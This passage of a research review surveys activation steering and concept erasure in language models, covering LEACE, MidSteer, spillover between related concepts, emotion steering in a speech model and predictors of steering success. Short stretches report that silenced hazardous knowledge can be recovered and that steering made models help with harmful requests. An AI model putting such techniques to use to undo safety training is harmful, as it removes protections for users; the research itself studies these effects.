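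A developer who erases hazardous virology would face the same conflict if texts on it also tend to discuss vaccines. To make hazardous virology undetectable across all texts, the developer would have to either remove some evidence of vaccines or distort the association between the two topics to hide it.

### Switching one concept for another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to steering. The usual way to remove a concept is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along the concept's steering vector. The paper proves that this is the same as LEACE when activations vary equally in every direction. Subtracting that part twice reverses it, which is a common way to switch between concepts. But the reversal works in both directions, so if it turns dogs into cats, it also turns cats into dogs.

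Their method, MidSteer, works in one direction only. To replace b with a, it computes

x + (a − b) · [bᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [bᵀΣ⁻¹b]

where a and b now stand for each concept's covariance with the activations. The fraction is the same measurement that LEACE uses to tell how much of b is present. MidSteer then moves the activation by that amount along a − b, the direct contrast, which is short when the concepts are close. The formula also predicts where the side effects will fall. Any third concept that resembles b gives a positive measurement, so MidSteer pushes it toward a too.

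Gaintseva and colleagues tried replacing one concept with another in Llama 2 7B, using three pairs of concepts. They asked the model questions about each concept, such as how to take care of one, and GPT-4o-mini scored how relevant the answers were to the old and the new concept, from 0 to 10. They also asked about four other concepts, including legislators, that have little to do with any of the pairs.

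| Switch | Plain steering, strength 3 (old / new) | MidSteer, strength 3 (old / new) | Related bystander, MidSteer at strength 5 | Legislators, MidSteer at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 4.9 / 5.1 | 0.7 / 9.2 | Wolves: 9.5 → 6.3 | 8.9 → 8.5 |
| Horse to motorcycle | 1.4 / 7.8 | 0.1 / 9.5 | Cows: 9.8 → 7.8 | 8.9 → 8.7 |
| Chihuahua to muffin | 0.6 / 5.0 | 0.2 / 7.9 | Dogs: 9.7 → 3.7 | 8.8 → 8.5 |

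The effects on untargeted concepts fit the prediction. At strength 5, answers about wolves scored 3.9 for relevance to cats, up from 0, while answers about legislators scored 0.3. This damage was avoidable, because MidSteer had already switched the source concept to cats at strength 3, where answers about wolves still scored 9.2 for relevance to wolves. A developer who needs strong steering has less room for error when other concepts are close to the source concept.

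The effect of closeness between the source and the target is harder to judge from these results. When switching from dogs to cats, plain steering left a good deal of dog-related content in the answers, as we'd expect if the two are hard to separate. But it was no better at producing muffins in place of chihuahuas, though the two aren't close in meaning. With MidSteer, switching from dogs to cats worked nearly as well as switching from horses to motorcycles, and better than switching from chihuahuas to muffins. Three pairs aren't enough to find a trend, and Gaintseva and colleagues chose them by meaning rather than by measured angle.

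The strengths in the table also show a limit of the theory, since the geometry at one set of layers evidently doesn't determine what a language model will write. In the formula above, MidSteer has a strength of 1 and matches the covariances exactly, so the switch should be complete. But at that strength, answers to questions about dogs still scored 9.5 for dogs and 0.4 for cats. In SDXL, an image generator, a strength of 1 was enough to turn horses into motorcycles.

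### Deleting a concept or only silencing it

All the edits so far change the activations, but a model could also keep them and leave the concept out of its output. To compare the two approaches, Samanta and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress 16 artificial features into four numbers and reconstruct them. Each feature was present in about a tenth of the inputs. They fixed the directions of two features, A and B, to be exact opposites, then tried to remove B without harming A.

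In 30 such networks, LEACE made B undetectable. The chance that an input with B gave a higher output for B than an input without it fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But the average squared error on A roughly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.044. Samanta and colleagues then left the activations alone and trained the output for B to stay near zero. The chance again fell to 0.50, and the error on A didn't change.

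However, restoring a single number, the constant that the network adds to B's output before the ReLU, raised detection of the silenced feature to 0.82. The activations still contained B, but its output had fallen too low to pass through the ReLU.

Recovery was harder when Samanta and colleagues also let the encoder, the part that computes the activations, change during training. Restoring the constant then had no effect, and a linear probe did little better than chance. But a more flexible classifier still detected B with a score of 0.72, down from 0.93 before the intervention. So even when B is missing from the output and a linear probe fails to detect it, that is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

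In this network, training the output for B can't affect the output for A, because the encoder is fixed and each feature has its own output weights. But a language model's outputs are tokens, so it has no separate output for hazardous virology. Texts on that subject and texts on vaccines need most of the same tokens.

The choice of opposite features also matters. The amplification bound depends on r², so a linear edit is as difficult at a cosine similarity of −0.99 as at 0.99. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it filters out interference between opposite features. If A and B pointed in nearly the same direction, A would raise the reading for B and cause a false alarm. Similar concepts should therefore be harder to tell apart in the output than the opposite ones in this experiment. Samanta and colleagues varied the angle only from opposite to perpendicular. Over that range, detection after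 restoring the constant stayed between 0.81 and 0.82, so the angle barely affected how much of B they could recover.

Another of their experiments suggests how related concepts may differ from unrelated ones. Starting from networks with a silenced B, they trained only the other 15 outputs. The vector for B shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, although nothing in the training penalised B directly. B occurred independently of the other features, so it only interfered with their reconstruction, and training reduced that interference. Samanta and colleagues point out that the reasoning changes when features are correlated, because part of B then helps reconstruct the others. Training a model to remember vaccine science might similarly help preserve some of the hazardous virology that a developer is trying to remove.

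## Do steering experiments show more errors between close concepts?

According to the geometry, spillover should be proportional to the cosine similarity between two concept directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) tested whether a model's answers follow the same rule.

They used 32 scales between opposites, such as soft to hard or beautiful to ugly, and 360 words that Americans had rated on those scales in a survey. For each scale, they computed activation vectors for ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the ten differences to get a direction for the scale. Then they asked the model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard", while pushing the activations for "piano" along a different scale, for example toward "beautiful". They measured spillover as the resulting change in the probability of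 "soft". They pushed only the activations at the tokens of "piano", so the push could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the piano.

The cosine similarity between two scales strongly predicted both the size and the sign of the spillover. This held in one small and one large model from each of the Llama and Qwen3 families. Scales with similar directions also tended to be ones on which people in the survey rated the same words similarly. When steering toward beauty also makes a model describe a piano as softer, the spillover therefore matches an association that people make, but it is still an error for a developer who wants to change only beauty.

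Kozlowski and Boutyline left out four scales that were too similar to others, such as trustworthy–untrustworthy, which nearly duplicated true–untrue. Their results are therefore good evidence about moderately related scales but weaker for near-synonyms, where the geometry predicts the worst spillover.

Spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, but the intended effect was also about ten times smaller for a push of the same relative length. Pushing harder to restore the intended effect would presumably restore the spillover as well. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also gives little reason to expect that size helps. It steered 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or eagle and dolphin, in models of different sizes. Specificity at first seemed to improve with size, but this depended on a particular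 combination of measurement choices, and none of four alternative analyses found a significant trend. However, some of the pairs, such as piano and dinosaur, weren't closely related.

### Emotions in a speech model

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) tried to make Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, sound angry, happy, sad or surprised. Three of these concepts are close to each other, and the fourth is not close to them.

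Kuli computed the vectors from recordings of ten English speakers, with 800 clips for each emotion and 800 neutral ones. For each clip, Kuli replaced Moshi's audio output with the recording and its internal text with the transcript, so Moshi processed the recording as its own speech. The vector for an emotion was the average activation near the end of its clips minus the average for neutral clips.

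Kuli then added each vector at three of Moshi's 32 layers while the model read aloud 720 sentences with no emotional content. The words were the same in every condition, so only the delivery could change. The classifier emotion2vec gave each clip a probability for each emotion, and Kuli compared these probabilities with the average for real recordings of that emotion.

| Requested emotion | Steered speech | Real speech | Share of real speech | Strongest rival emotion |
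|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.448 | 145% | Happy, 0.037 |
| Happy | 0.481 | 0.633 | 76% | Surprise, 0.276 |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.458 | 30% | Happy, 0.463 |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.717 | 25% | Happy, 0.328 |

Moshi sounded sad when Kuli steered it toward sadness and mostly happy when steered toward happiness, but when steered toward anger or surprise, it sounded happy more than anything else. When Moshi answered a speaker in its own words, anger reached 26% and surprise 31%, almost the same as before, while sadness reached only 70%. Those figures are noisier because most of the replies had too little voice to score. Random vectors of the same length changed the emotion scores very little, so the emotion vectors caused the effects.

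The 145% for sadness is misleading. Kuli discarded steered clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voice, but didn't apply this filter to the real recordings behind the reference score. Sad speech scored 0.720 in another set of real recordings that did pass the filter. Using that set as the reference would put steered sadness at 90%, happiness at 73%, surprise at 23% and anger at 22%. Sadness would still be well above the two failures, surprise and anger, but steered sad speech would no longer score as sadder than real sad speech.

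To see whether the vectors themselves explained the gap, Kuli built each one twice, using two separate halves of the speakers. The two "angry" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, while "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other had 0.60. The two "happy" vectors had a similarity of 0.60, while "happy" and "surprise" had 0.59. So for these pairs, changing the emotion as well as the speakers lowered the similarity only slightly more than changing the speakers alone. The two "sad" vectors were far more similar to each other than to any other emotion's vector, by a margin of 0.58.

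After correcting for noise by dividing by an emotion's similarity to itself, the similarity is about 0.92 between "angry" and "surprise" and about 0.98 between "happy" and "surprise". The noise probably comes from having only five speakers in each half rather than too few clips. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts from written stories. Two vectors built from separate sets of 500 stories per side had a similarity of more than 0.99. Their stories also came in matched pairs, which reduces noise.

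### What the Moshi result does and doesn't show

The cosines fit the broad pattern of one success and two failures, but they don't explain which emotion the failed steering produced instead. The nearest vector to "angry" was "surprise", yet speech steered toward anger shifted toward happiness, possibly because Moshi sounds somewhat happy by default. Without steering, the average scores were 0.163 for happiness, 0.004 for surprise and 0.001 for anger. Steering toward anger raised anger by 0.176 and happiness by 0.165, so happiness, which started higher, stayed higher.

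Steering toward surprise failed more clearly: it raised happiness more than twice as much as it raised surprise. The happy vector produced more surprise (0.276) than the surprise vector did (0.136). Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry.

Moshi's activations contained more information about the emotions than the vectors did. Kuli trained a linear probe to tell anger, happiness and surprise apart, and tested it on speakers it hadn't heard. At layer 24 its accuracy was 0.68, where guessing gives 0.33. Accuracy was about the same for separating anger from surprise (0.88) as for separating anger from sadness (0.85), although the vectors for anger and surprise were nearly the same and those for anger and sadness were far apart.

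Kuli trained the probe to distinguish emotions from one another, but built the vectors by comparing each emotion with neutral speech. Anger, happiness and surprise all make a voice more excited, and this shared change dominates all three vectors. A direct contrast, such as anger minus happiness, would be perpendicular to the shared part if the two vectors had equal length.

Kuli tried removing the part the four vectors share, but didn't steer with a direct contrast. The shared part was the single direction that best summarised all four. Its cosine similarity was 0.89 to 0.94 with the vectors for anger, happiness and surprise, but only about 0.25 in absolute value with the sadness vector. Kuli removed some or all of this direction from each vector, rescaled the vector to its usual length and steered 240 sentences.

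| Shared part kept | Angry | Happy | Surprise | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.139 | 0.647 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.044 | 0.644 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.031 | 0.701 |

With half of the shared part removed, anger scored higher than happiness for the first time, as the happiness score fell from 0.334 to 0.162. The speech also became easier to understand. But surprise got worse, and removing all of the shared part left almost no anger either. This makes sense because Moshi started from neutral speech. A neutral voice has to become more excited as well as more angry to sound angry, so the shared part is necessary, though it would be unnecessary for turning happy speech into angry speech.

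The study therefore provides limited evidence about closeness. Every steering attempt started from roughly neutral speech and aimed for one of several emotions that are close to each other but far from neutral. Kuli showed that this often produces an emotion close to the target instead of the target itself. No one has tested steering Moshi the shorter distance from one of these emotions to another, which the geometry suggests should be easier.

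Moshi's output stage also caused part of the failure. When Kuli fed real recordings through it and scored the result, the score for anger fell from 0.791 to 0.315, while happiness kept 85% of its score, surprise 77% and sadness 65%. Measured against what Moshi can voice, steered anger reached 56% rather than 25%. Surprise stayed at 30%, so the vector is the more likely cause of its low score.

The evidence is also limited. With only four emotions, three of them close together, the experiment is little more than one comparison between a group of close concepts and a distant one, sadness. Distance is not the only difference, since sad speech is typically slow and quiet. All the scores came from one classifier, with no human listeners. Steering also damaged the speech. A speech recogniser got about 24% of the words wrong without steering, 51% with the sad vector and 72% with the surprise vector.

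A concept can also be hard to steer even when it has no close neighbours. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used a set of round objects whose size was unrelated to their kind. Steered models still matched human judgements of size worse than human judgements of kind.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found less interference in models that recognise emotions in recordings. Amplifying the neurons most specific to one emotion raised accuracy on that emotion by two to three percentage points and hardly changed average accuracy on the others. But because the intended effect was so small, even spillover that was large relative to it would be only about a point, and an average over the other emotions could hide confusion between two of them. Steering harder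 also made the effect less specific to the target emotion.

### Related concepts in mathematics

Mathematical concepts allow a stricter definition of "related" than emotions do. For example, every field is a ring, so "ring" is a parent of "field". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* used the parent's vector to steer texts about the child concept for twelve such pairs, in two language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It then measured the movement along the vectors of all 136 concepts.

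The parent, which was the steering target, moved most on average, followed by its relatives (its other children, its siblings and its own parents). Unrelated concepts moved much less, so the spillover went mainly to relatives. But the steering was far from precise. The parent's median rank among the 136 concepts was only 17th to 48th, which means at least 16 other concepts typically moved further than it did.

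A poor rank doesn't prove that steering brought other concepts into the text, because the measurement isn't very specific. When the researcher instead inserted real sentences about the parent into unsteered texts, the parent ranked only 44th to 86th. Steering in fact added very little of anything. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the parent's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words, and a language model acting as judge didn't find the texts to be more about the parent.

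The study also tested the problem that probably affected Moshi, a shared component that comes from the baseline. It built each vector in two ways. One subtracted the average activation on general mathematical texts, and the other subtracted the average over all the concepts. In the first version, two concepts' vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the larger model. In the second, called centring, it was about zero. Steering with both versions at the same strength gave these results on texts about the child:

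| Model and baseline | Movement of the parent | Movement of the child |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, general mathematics | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| 32 billion, average of all concepts | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 7 billion, general mathematics | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| 7 billion, average of all concepts | +0.05 | −0.07 |

The numbers are in standard deviations of the unsteered reading. In the larger model, centring removed most of the spillover to the child and kept most of the intended effect, but in the smaller model it removed most of the intended effect too. Some of the improvement may also come from the measurement, if the vectors used to measure the change were centred along with the steering vectors.

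Steering can evidently move a model's readings from one close concept to another without much change in what it writes. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, so the two concepts are close. Steering texts about monoids along the difference between the two concepts' vectors raised the reading for "group" by 0.42 standard deviations and lowered the one for "monoid" by 0.59, as a clean replacement should. But other differences of the same kind had weak effects or none, and the judge found no corresponding change in the texts.

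### Four values in answers about climate

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured spillover in longer texts. They steered answers to questions about climate change toward one of four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. Another language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. A result of 50% means steering made no difference.

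They built one set of directions by taking the model's activations when prompted to answer as someone who held each value and subtracting its activations under a neutral prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarities between these directions were 0.70 to 0.85. As with Moshi, much of this similarity came from a component that all the vectors shared. A second set came from classifiers trained to detect each value in a question, and these directions were nearly perpendicular, with similarities below 0.20.

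Pan and colleagues also derived a correction for the overlap, which raises the reading for one value and leaves the others alone. For two values, it is the perpendicular push described earlier. With a similarity of 0.8, the developer adds 2.78 times the target's direction and subtracts 2.22 times the neighbour's. For any number of values, the weights come from inverting the matrix of their cosine similarities. The main test, on Llama 3.2 3B with 200 questions, gave these results:

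| Directions | Emphasis on the target value | Emphasis on the other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Overlapping, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Nearly perpendicular | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that overlap causes spillover, but the rest of the table makes that doubtful. They describe uncorrected steering as raising all the values together, but the emphasis on the other values was 49.4%, so on average it didn't rise. If overlap were the problem, the nearly perpendicular directions should have caused far less spillover than the overlapping ones, but they performed no better.

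The correction also did not work quite as the geometry predicts. It should have left the other values at about 50%, but it pushed them down to 42.9%. Most of the gain came from this drop, since the target itself rose by only 1.6 points. Perhaps an answer of limited length that dwells on social justice has less room for economics, in which case some of the apparent specificity is just an effect of the length limit. If the correction works by removing overlap, it should also have helped less in a second test, on four principles of medical ethics whose directions overlapped much less. Instead it added 11.7 points there, compared with 8.1 for climate.

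Closeness may matter more when a developer has many values to keep apart. When Pan and colleagues expanded the set to eight or ten values, uncorrected steering raised the other values about 3.5 points more than the target. Corrected steering still favoured the target, by 9.0 points with eight values and 6.7 with ten. But with more values the judge also had to make finer distinctions, and judges from different model families agreed only moderately on individual answers.

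These results are harder to reconcile with Kozlowski and Boutyline's than they first appear. Kozlowski and Boutyline varied the similarity between scales but kept the method the same, whereas the researchers who compared overlapping with perpendicular directions also changed how they built the directions. The outputs also differ, because a choice between "soft" and "hard" follows almost immediately from the model's reading of one word, while a long answer depends on hundreds of later steps. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) similarly found that the overlap between two concepts' routes didn't predict the leakage between them in a model that sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks.

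### Traits that seem to belong together

Personality traits are useful for studying spillover because people have strong expectations about which ones go together. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) induced each of 24 traits separately in three models and measured the effect on the other 23. The study used prompts and further training instead of steering vectors, so the geometric prediction may not apply, but it is unusually thorough in measuring effects on related traits.

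Other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some tended to rise and fall together in recognisable families. One family was narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence, and another was agreeableness and concern for the user. To test whether similarity in meaning predicted spillover, Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recall the correlations psychologists had found between the corresponding human traits. These correlations only weakly predicted the spillover from training on example answers, with a rank correlation of 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs most strongly correlated in people.

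A cruder rule, which predicts a trait's spillover from its average change when any other trait was the target, did better, with a correlation of 0.58. Much of what looks like spillover from one trait to a related one is therefore a general drift. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was mostly back toward the model's behaviour before chat training. An experimenter who trained a model to be more spiteful and found it less caring might conclude that the two traits are linked, even though training on many other traits would have had a similar effect.

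Spillover was also less symmetric than it would be if closeness alone determined it, since A is as close to B as B is to A. In training on example answers, the effect of A on B correlated only weakly (0.18) with the effect of B on A. The correlation was 0.56 for reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward for showing the trait. However, Hunter and colleagues removed test questions whose answers also revealed other traits. This probably hid some of the overlap between the most similar traits, so the results may understate the effect of closeness.

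Activation steering of safety-related behaviours gives equally uneven results. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five steering methods to three models to change how readily they answered harmful requests, how often they hallucinated and how biased they were, then measured what else changed. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, while social behaviours such as flattery changed most, whichever behaviour was the target.

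Some of the concepts closest in meaning were only loosely connected. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to help with harmful requests also made it far more willing to endorse immoral acts and toxic statements, but the effect was negligible in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the text in the prompt also shifted political views, a seemingly unrelated subject, moving Gemma 2 2B to the left and Llama 3.1 8B to the right.

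Steering toward two traits at once is another way to look for interference. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward all 171 pairs of 19 traits, adding both vectors at the same layer. In some pairs, both traits came out much weaker than when steered alone. This never happened when the model already showed one of the traits by default, as it did for three of the 19, so default behavior matters for interference too. The design makes the role of closeness hard to isolate. The sum of two equal-length vectors is 1.41 times as long as either one if they are perpendicular, but 1.95 times as long if their cosine similarity is 0.9. Similar pairs therefore get stronger steering, which can damage the text whether or not the traits interfere.

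## When does closeness fail to predict how well steering works?

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) found no trend between closeness and how well steering works among 17 languages. We would expect such a trend if close neighbours made a concept hard to steer.

Rahbar used XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model, and pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". For each language, Rahbar trained a linear probe to tell the correct sentence from the incorrect one, using the activation at the verb in the model's middle layer, and took the probe's direction as a steering vector. Rahbar then added one language's vector while the model processed sentences in another, and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the correct sentence. The 17 languages give 272 ordered pairs. The distances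 between languages came from a database of grammatical features, in which English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

The benefit of steering had almost no correlation with distance (0.08, p = 0.59), although the vectors clearly worked. Compared with random vectors of the same size, a language's own vector increased the ratio of the correct sentence's probability to the incorrect one's by a factor of about 500. Vectors from other languages increased it by a factor of about 17, and they beat the random vectors in 223 of the 272 pairs.

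### Why languages are the units

A trend did appear at one stage of the analysis. Random vectors seemed to have more effect on languages unlike the rest, so Rahbar subtracted the average effect of 20 random vectors on each language. The correlation then became −0.22, so vectors worked slightly better between similar languages. This would be highly significant (p = 0.0006) if the 272 pairs were independent.

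The pairs aren't independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. Suppose the model handles Turkish badly because of how it splits Turkish words into tokens. All 32 pairs with Turkish may then show a small benefit, and since Turkish is far from most of the other languages, they will look like evidence that distance matters. A test that treats them as 32 separate observations will greatly overstate the strength of that evidence, because all 32 results come from one tokenization problem.

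Rahbar therefore shuffled the names of the languages 10,000 times, keeping each language's results together. About 15% of the shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one by chance (p = 0.155).

This null result has little bearing on whether close concepts are hard to separate. Rahbar steered toward a single concept, grammatical agreement, and varied the distance between the language that supplied the vector and the language that received it. Since Rahbar didn't measure side effects on a neighbouring language, a trend would have shown only that vectors transfer better between similar languages, not that similar languages interfere with each other. Seventeen languages are also too few to rule out a moderate trend, and in four of them (Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic) the probe did no better than guessing.

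### Do related languages need smaller pushes?

Changing a model's answer language is closer to the problem, because the developer wants Danish and not Norwegian. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The researchers steered the model toward each language and scored whether the answer was in that language and whether it was relevant. As in other studies, the vectors of related languages clustered, and the researchers suggested that steering between related languages "might require smaller interventions".

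They didn't test this suggestion. They rescaled every difference-of-means vector to length 1 and used the same strength for all languages, 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 10 in Aya Expanse 8B. Testing it would require finding the smallest strength that switches the output from Spanish to Portuguese and comparing it with the smallest strength that switches it from Japanese to Arabic.

The scores for individual languages are also inconclusive. In Llama, steering worked well for many languages with close relatives, such as Portuguese (95.8 out of 100) and Ukrainian (92.9), and badly for Georgian (32.9) and Tibetan (8.5), which have no close relative in the benchmark. This looks like evidence against the claim that close relatives make steering harder, but Georgian and Tibetan also have much less digital text, which may explain their low scores.

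The results for Aya hint that closeness does matter. Only 69% of the answers steered toward Danish were in Danish, with 70% for Norwegian and 61% for Slovak, compared with 97% for Czech. Danish and Norwegian are easy to mix up, and so are Slovak and Czech. A different method, which acted on language-specific neurons, reached 99.7% for Danish and 98.5% for Slovak, so the model can write both languages and the language identification software can recognise them. The problem must therefore lie in the vector, the layer or the strength. But steering toward Swedish, which also has close relatives, succeeded 95% of the time. It would help to know which languages the failed answers were in.

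### Leakage between expert paths

*What MoE Routing Controls* compared leakage with overlap directly. Its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 small subnetworks called experts in each layer, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers recorded which expert ranked first at each layer for words about religion, and took the most common of these experts as religion's path. They did the same for eight other subjects, including money, law and nature. To steer, they raised the router's scores for the experts on a path in 16 middle layers, then measured how the probability of each subject's words changed.

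The paths for religion and money each raised their own words the most, as intended. But the path for nature raised religious words by 1.67 (in log-odds) and lowered words about nature by 0.40, and the path for law raised religious words by 0.70, about as much as legal ones (0.55). If overlap caused this leakage, subjects that share more experts should leak into each other more, but the agreement between two paths didn't predict the leakage. Religion may be easy to evoke in this model, much as failed steering tended to make Moshi sound happy.

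The researchers also checked whether subjects with a more distinctive vocabulary were easier to steer. They measured distinctiveness by how much more similar a subject's word vectors were to each other than to those of other subjects. Its correlation with steering success was only 0.11, but with nine subjects, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

These two results are only weak evidence against the idea that closeness determines success. The nine subjects are broad and mostly far apart, with no pair as close as "afraid" and "scared", so the experiment covers little of the range where the geometry predicts serious trouble. The experiment also changes which experts process a token rather than adding a vector to its activation, so the rule that spillover is proportional to cosine similarity may not apply. Steering toward religion raised the probability of religious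 words about sevenfold compared with a random path, but it left the text the model wrote largely unchanged.

### Agreement among the examples

Other properties predict steering success better than closeness does. One is whether the examples used to build a vector agree with each other. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter study of the same 36 behaviours that Braun examined, took the difference in activations for each pair of answers, δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, and compared it with the steering vector v, the average of all the differences:

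agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(δᵢ, v)

Agreement is close to 1 when the differences all point the same way and near 0 when they scatter, in which case the average describes hardly any of the examples well. In Llama 2 7B, behaviours with higher agreement responded more strongly to steering, and steering moved the model away from the intended answer on fewer prompts. Across all behaviours, this happened on about a third of the test prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours.

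Braun and colleagues found the same for a measure of separability, which is the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering vector, divided by the spread of the activations along it. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found practically no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviours between steering success and how far apart the positive and negative examples were. Their measure ignores the spread, and two groups with distant averages can still overlap if both are wide, so the two findings are compatible.

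Agreement also depends on closeness when a vector contrasts two close concepts. If ‖d‖ is again the true distance between them and T₁ + T₂ the noise, a typical example's difference has a cosine similarity with the true direction of roughly

‖d‖ / √(‖d‖² + T₁ + T₂)

With the invented numbers from the first section, where T₁ + T₂ is 200, this gives 0.82 for concepts 20 units apart and 0.14 for concepts 2 units apart. Closeness may therefore make steering harder partly by lowering agreement. Braun and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this happens, because they contrasted each behaviour with its opposite or its absence, not with a neighbouring behaviour.

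### Rotation across contexts

The examples can also disagree in a systematic way, when a concept needs a different push in different contexts. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this for 20 concepts, among them humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions for each concept, and the researchers combined every pair with every question, which gave 500 differences in activations. Their measure is

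average cosine between differences for the same question / average cosine between all differences

A value near 1 means the direction is about as consistent across questions as within one question. A higher value means the direction changes from question to question. Robertson and colleagues call this ratio "granularity", but other researchers use that word for how detailed or specific a target is.

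They then searched for the best layer and strength for each concept in three models, scoring each attempt by the average of how well the answer expressed the concept and how coherent it was. The best score tended to be lower for concepts whose direction rotated more, with a correlation of −0.46. This figure pools 60 combinations of model and concept, with each concept appearing three times, so it has the same problem as Rahbar's language pairs. But the trend also holds within each model. The published values for the 20 concepts give rank correlations of −0.38 in Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 in Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 in Gemma 2 2B. These correlations are moderate, so other factors evidently matter too.

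Closeness can fail to predict how well steering works because of how the answers are scored. Apathy and self-deprecation had the lowest scores in Gemma 3 27B, 74.2 and 76.2, although neither rotates unusually. Instructing the model to show these traits led to even lower scores on average (63.7 and 68.4), because the judge rated the answers as fairly incoherent. Some traits may score badly under this measure no matter how a developer produces them.

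The search also showed that the best layer varies a lot between concepts. If researchers steer every concept at the same layer, as Rahbar did with languages, a concept may seem hard to steer only because that layer is a poor choice for it.

### Alignment with the output

A third predictor is how directly a concept's representation leads to the right word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures this by applying the model's output stage, which scores each possible next token, to the activation at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score.

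For each concept, the study compared the highest linear accuracy at any layer with the largest increase in the target answer's probability from steering. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, across 24 sets of prompts that each had two possible kinds of answer.

This leads to three cases:

- If even a nonlinear probe can't recover the answer, the model hasn't represented the concept at that layer, and no steering method should work there.
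- If a nonlinear probe recovers it but linear accuracy is low, the concept is present but not aligned with the output, and a difference-of-means vector fails.
- If linear accuracy is high, the vector usually works.

A developer may be able to detect a concept but not steer with it. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe classified a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. In *CLaS-Bench*, linear probes identified languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, but steering with the probes' directions scored 48.6 on average in Llama, compared with 84.5 for difference of means.

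The high correlations partly reflect the many concepts that had a linear accuracy near zero and didn't respond to steering. Among concepts with a linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three. Across tasks that differed in format and number of answers, it was only 0.18 and not significant. All the answers were single tokens, so the measure may not work for a broad subject such as virology.

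In one demonstration, the researchers steered between two close concepts by pushing prompts about London toward Paris, another European capital. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, where linear accuracy was 0.20, the model wrote that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris. At layer 13, where linear accuracy was zero, steering had no effect. The two cities were equally close in meaning in both attempts, so closeness can't explain the different results.

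### Narrow targets

Two recent studies found that narrow targets are hard to steer, but this isn't evidence about closeness, because a narrow concept doesn't necessarily have close neighbours. Writing in capitals, for example, is narrow but has no obvious neighbour, while joy is broad but has a near-synonym in happiness.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested each aim at three levels of detail, which they call granularity. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic, then do so in a celebratory way, and finally include the word "hooray". They scored answers by the same three criteria as *AXBENCH*, again combined with a harmonic mean, but on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaged over personality, sentiment and language features, Gemma 2 9B scored as follows:

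| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS (a vector trained on preferred answers) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Difference of means did about as well as an instruction at the broadest level and only slightly worse at the next, but it failed almost completely on exact wording. The method is a likelier cause than the model, which included the required words when prompted to. A steering vector affects every token of the answer, but a required word like "hooray" needs to appear only once. A trained vector did better, so averaging the examples probably loses some of the information needed.

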